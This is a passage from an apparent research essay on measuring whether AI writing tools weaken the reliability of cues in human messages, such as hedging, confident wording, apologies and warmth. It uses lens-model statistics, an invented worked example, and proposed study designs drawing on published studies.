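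*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application from 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Researchers call this correlation *achievement*.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give an equation that breaks achievement into parts:

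achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √[(1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²)]

Re is how well the best weighted combination of the cues predicts the fact. Rs is how consistently the judge applies her own weights, and G is how closely the predictions from her weights match those from the best weights. C measures agreement that the weighted cues don't explain, and is usually close to zero.

Across 259 laboratory and field settings, G averaged 0.81, Re 0.79 and Rs 0.80. With C at zero, those values give an achievement of 0.51. If AI halved Re, achievement would drop to about 0.26 even if readers judged as carefully as before. Rs would fall instead if readers began to doubt messages haphazardly.

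Validity and use can combine in four ways.

| | Readers rely on the cue | Readers mostly ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| **The cue predicts the outcome** | Healthy | Discounted without cause |
| **The cue no longer predicts it** | Eroded and unnoticed | Eroded and noticed |

Real cases can fall between these categories. Employers on Freelancer.com, for example, gave tailored letters less weight, but still more than the letters' loss of validity justified.

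Distrust can also be misplaced. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), people played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, with each other and with an AI system called Cicero. Players suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of other people's. Yet the researchers detected more broken commitments from people than from Cicero. A broken commitment isn't always a lie, but the players' suspicion doesn't seem to have matched the evidence. They also caught only five of the 45 deliberate lies they told each other.

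A single measurement can't show that a cue has eroded, because the cue may never have worked. *Represented but misread* (2026) used a lens-model analysis to examine how AI systems judge whether reviews are truthful. After the later stages of training, all the systems treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, though this cue's correlation with the truth was only 0.03. They ignored first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue, which had a correlation of −0.33. Without earlier data, we can't tell whether length and detail ever predicted truthfulness, so we can't place this cue in the "eroded and unnoticed" box, even though the result looks like it belongs there.

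### The statistics on a small example

Suppose a team collects 200 answers from the appliance forum before AI writing tools arrive and another 200 afterwards. It finds out which repairs worked and asks readers how likely each answer is to be right. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Period | Wording | Right | Wrong | Readers' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Flat | 60 | 20 | 70% |
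| Before | Hedged | 40 | 80 | 45% |
| After | Flat | 60 | 50 | 68% |
| After | Hedged | 40 | 50 | 46% |

The first four statistics below measure validity and the last measures use.

| Statistic | Data needed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of flat wording | Wording and outcomes | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Correlation of flat wording with being right | Wording and outcomes | 0.41 | 0.10 |
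| Mutual information | Wording and outcomes | 0.12 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Weight of flat wording in a regression of outcomes | Wording and outcomes | 42 points | 10 points |
| Weight of flat wording in a regression of judgments | Wording and readers' estimates | 25 points | 22 points |

The likelihood ratio before AI is (60/100) / (20/100) = 3. The correlation is (60 × 80 − 20 × 40) / √(100 × 100 × 80 × 120) ≈ 0.41. Mutual information is the measure in bits calculated earlier for the whole forum.

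A regression finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others. With a single yes-or-no cue, the weight is the difference between two averages. Before AI, unhedged answers were right 75 per cent of the time and hedged ones 33 per cent, a gap of 42 points, but readers' estimates differed by only 25. Afterwards, the true gap was 10 points and the readers' gap was 22. Readers barely changed how much they relied on the cue, but because it had lost most of its value, they went from relying on it too little to relying on it too much.

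The likelihood ratio is the best main figure because it doesn't depend on how common right answers are, which can change both the correlation and the mutual information. Mutual information is also less reliable in small samples. Because it can't be negative, a useless cue would average about 0.004 bits in 200 answers by chance, which is half the "after" figure.

Regression is needed when messages differ in several ways. AI may make answers longer as well as more confident, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more. A simple comparison would therefore attribute some of length's effect on trust to confident wording.

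With samples of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 2.0 to 4.6 before AI and from 0.9 to 1.5 afterwards. These intervals are narrow enough to show a collapse in the cue's value but too wide to show a modest decline.

### Old messages with known outcomes

The cheapest design uses collections of messages written before ChatGPT, with recorded outcomes. Researchers would calculate each cue's validity in those messages, then do the same for recent messages from the same source.

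For hedges and confident wording, the outcome to check is whether the claim was right. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 55,099 forecasts with written reasons from Good Judgment Open, a site where people estimate the chances of political and other events. They scored each forecaster by the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. A 5 per cent forecast scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does.

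The 500 best forecasters made more uncertain statements than the 500 worst, while in the eyewitness studies hedged statements were more often wrong. These findings can both be true because the eyewitness studies compared statements rather than people. A careful forecaster may hedge more than a careless one and be right more often, while still hedging most where she knows least. A team should therefore estimate how well hedges predict accuracy both between people and within each person's messages, since AI could weaken either relationship without weakening the other.

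Zong and colleagues also trained programs to tell the best 500 forecasters from the worst 500 by their writing, and the programs were right about 70 per cent of the time. A team could train such a program on those forecasts, which end in April 2019, and test it on new ones. If its accuracy fell towards 50 per cent, the old signs of skill would have stopped working.

The most practical outcome to measure for an apology is whether the offence happens again. In *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) followed 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block for offences such as personal attacks. Moderators blocked 38.5 per cent of them again within six months. Editors who apologised during the block reoffended less often than those who didn't, and moderators were more likely to lift their blocks early. The records therefore contain evidence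 of both validity and use, a combination the apology experiments in the first section lacked.

But editors whose blocks ended early also reoffended less. An apology might therefore predict good behaviour partly because it wins lenient treatment, which makes people feel the system is fair. Comparing apologisers whose blocks ended early with those whose blocks didn't would help separate the two explanations. The records run to June 2018, and because they are public, a team could extend them to the present.

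A test of warmth needs an outcome that takes some sacrifice, such as helping someone later or staying loyal when betrayal would be advantageous. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) used 249 online games of Diplomacy to compare alliances in which one player eventually attacked the other with similar alliances that lasted. Players who would later betray their allies wrote more positively than players in the lasting alliances. They were also slightly more polite than their victims, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

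Warm wording can therefore be evidence against goodwill, with a likelihood ratio below 1, even when people write every message. The result may not hold among friends, because the game Diplomacy rewards treachery. Still, a team can't assume that warmth was a good cue before AI and blame AI for any low value it measures today.

No outcome can settle whether an apology or a kind word was sincere. An editor who feels remorse may still lose his temper again, and one who feels none may behave well to avoid another block. A thank-you note between strangers may have no later event to check. Researchers can ask senders privately and anonymously what they felt, which should make the answers more honest, but people may still flatter themselves. Researchers can therefore measure how much readers trust the wording of these messages, but not whether that trust is justified.

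The largest collection that spans the arrival of ChatGPT consists of 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed it in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. Among recent papers with no detected AI help, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Promotional language, which is closer to confident wording, showed the same reversal.

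This is strong evidence that polished prose no longer means what it did, but publication is a poor measure of validity. If reviewers dislike prose that sounds like AI, they could produce part of the reversal by rejecting valid work. The comparison also depends on a detector applied only to the abstracts.

### Panels that judge the same messages every year

To test whether readers are starting to discount a cue, researchers could ask a new group of readers each year to judge the same set of perhaps 400 messages, all written by people before ChatGPT and all with known outcomes. The validity of the cues can't change because the messages stay the same. If readers give a hedge or a warm phrase less weight than the previous year's readers did, they are discounting it.

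The instructions shouldn't mention AI, because earlier experiments found that reminders of it can make people suspicious. The study could show half the readers the date on each message, which would be from before ChatGPT's release. If only the readers who don't see dates give the cues less weight, the most likely reason is that they suspect AI may have written the messages.

The closest existing data come from a Reddit community whose members guess whether media are real or AI-generated. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reports that the community's odds of mistaking a real post for AI grew by about 16 per cent a month, while its odds of correctly identifying an AI post grew by about 14 per cent a month, just short of statistical significance. Members seem to have become more suspicious of all posts rather than better at telling the two apart.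 But they saw different posts each month, and the AI-generated ones may have changed too. Showing a panel the same messages each time avoids this problem.

The team would also need new messages to see what AI does to the cues. It could model this part of its study on *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues, then edited AI-written versions until they reflected their opinions. They left 77 per cent of the AI versions unchanged. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had written.

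The AI versions made the same writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points friendlier on 100-point scales. Writers whose own paragraphs had sounded unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained fewer than 3. Readers therefore saw smaller differences in confidence between writers, with the standard deviation falling from 24.1 to 20.5.

That narrowing suggests, but doesn't prove, that confident wording became less informative. Röttger and colleagues also asked writers how confident they were about each issue. Comparing those answers with readers' impressions, with and without AI, would show directly how well readers could still judge writers' confidence.

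### Staggered releases of writing tools

A company that gives some users an AI writing tool before others creates a natural experiment. The petition site Change.org launched one in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used a method called *difference-in-differences*:

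effect = (change in countries with the tool) − (change in Australia)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the countries equally, such as the general spread of ChatGPT. It works only if petitions would otherwise have changed in parallel across the countries. They had done so before the launch.

When writers had access to the tool, the typical petition grew by about 54 words, or 49 per cent, and petitions became more alike. Independent raters found these petitions better and more persuasive. Yet the share that attracted a comment within 30 days didn't rise, and may have fallen by 2.5 percentage points. Better writing had predicted more support before the tool was introduced, but afterwards the relationship was weaker or even negative.

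Comments and signatures are readers' responses, so these results concern how readers use the cue more than its validity. Readers may have suspected AI, or writers who had put in less work may have promoted their petitions less. To measure validity, researchers would need a site that records an outcome readers don't decide, such as whether a repair worked. They would also need to follow it for more than eleven weeks, because trust may change slowly.

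Corpus and colleagues measured the effect of having access to the tool rather than using it, so they didn't have to sort petitions with an unreliable detector. But the group with access includes people who ignore the tool. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues estimated that access made letters only 0.16 standard deviations more tailored, about an eighth of the effect of using the tool. If a site logs each use, as Freelancer.com did, a team can estimate both effects.

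### Games with a known share of AI messages

In a laboratory game, the team can set the share of AI messages. Participants would read repair answers and bet small sums on whether each was right. Different groups would see 0, 10, 30 or 50 per cent AI answers. Within each group, a third would learn the outcome every time, a third one time in ten, and a third never.

The pooled formula gives the cue's validity for each share of AI answers, and the team could compare that validity with the weight readers give the cue. At the end, everyone would judge 30 answers that the experimenters truthfully label as human. If readers who had seen many misleading AI answers gave less weight to hedges or confident wording in these human answers, their distrust would have spread from AI to human writers.

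Telling participants how reliable the cues are may help more than telling them whether they were right. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the most effective feedback in learning studies was information about the task, such as the true weights of the cues. Experimenters could tell another group at the start how often flat answers are right. If only that group adjusted, publishing such figures might also help readers outside the experiment.

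The settings that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed had 19 participants on average, each making 88 judgments. Twelve groups of that size would need about 230 people, which is affordable. But small bets on strangers' answers can't show how people judge an apology from someone close to them, such as a brother.

### What could distort the results

The missing baseline is the hardest problem to fix. Messages from 2021 survive, but nobody can now directly measure how much readers trusted them then. A panel that started in 2026 would miss any discounting that had already happened. The best substitutes are decisions that people recorded at the time, such as Wikipedia moderators' responses to apologies.

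Unreliable AI detection can make a cue seem to have lost value when it hasn't. Suppose AI writes half the forum's answers, and a detector catches half of those and never flags a person's answer. A third of the answers labeled human would then come from AI. Flat wording in that group would have a likelihood ratio of 1.9, so the team might conclude that people's confidence had lost most of its value, even though flat wording in the answers people wrote still had a ratio of 6.

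Detectors can also give conflicting results. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used two on 223,775 comments. The first, which could reliably recognise only text from GPT-4o in these comments, indicated that AI-written comments had fallen by 5.7 per cent in communities where people seek information, relative to other communities. The second, which could also recognise text from Claude Sonnet 4, didn't show this fall. A team should test any detector on text from several AI systems and rely on records of access or use where it can.

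AI systems can also change during a study. While Change.org was testing its tool, changes to the tool's instructions caused abrupt changes in petition style. Researchers should record which version wrote each message and give every new version the same prompts, so they can tell a change in the AI's writing style from a change in readers.

People may also change how they write, sometimes because they know researchers are watching. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers were told that an AI detector would check their work. When judges compared a warned writer's text with an unwarned writer's, they picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54 per cent of the time, and differences in AI use didn't explain their choices. Researchers measuring a cue should therefore not mention detection to writers beforehand.

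Slower changes are harder to trace to a cause. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compared how the language of scientific abstracts changed after 2022. The pattern was almost the same in three collections from the preprint server arXiv, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.95, but less similar in medical abstracts. According to the paper, similar patterns needn't have the same cause. Scientists may be pasting in AI text or starting to write like it themselves. Asking a comparable group each year to write by hand, in a room without computers, would show how much people's own writing had changed.

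### What results would count as erosion

The team should publish its criteria before it collects any data. With four cues and several statistics, something will probably fall by chance.

A reasonable threshold for erosion is that the logarithm of a cue's likelihood ratio moves at least a third of the way to zero, with a confidence interval that excludes no change. The logarithm measures how far a cue is from being useless, because a useless cue has a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of 0. A ratio of 3 would have to fall to about 2.1, and a hedge's ratio of 0.33 would have to rise to about 0.48. If AI is the cause, the change should also be larger where people got AI writing tools earlier. If it is just as large where hardly anyone has them, AI probably isn't the cause.

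If the cue has lost value, the regression of judgments shows whether readers noticed. In the forum example, readers would have had to cut the cue's weight from 25 points to about 10 to match its new value.

Finding no significant change doesn't show that a cue has kept its value, because a small study may have missed a real fall. The team should conclude that there was no erosion only if its confidence interval rules out a fall of a third. With the forum's starting figures, it would need roughly 900 answers in each period for an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a fall, and roughly 1,100 for the same chance of ruling one out. A result that neither shows a significant fall nor rules out a fall of a third is inconclusive.

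If readers had only become more suspicious, the cues' validity would stay stable while their use fell. Cues in new messages would predict outcomes as well as before, but readers on the yearly panel would give less weight to the old human messages, especially the undated ones. Complaints about AI can't by themselves establish either mere suspicion or erosion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* found that Amazon reviewers had called two books AI-generated even though neither could contain any AI text. The reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean generic or repetitive.
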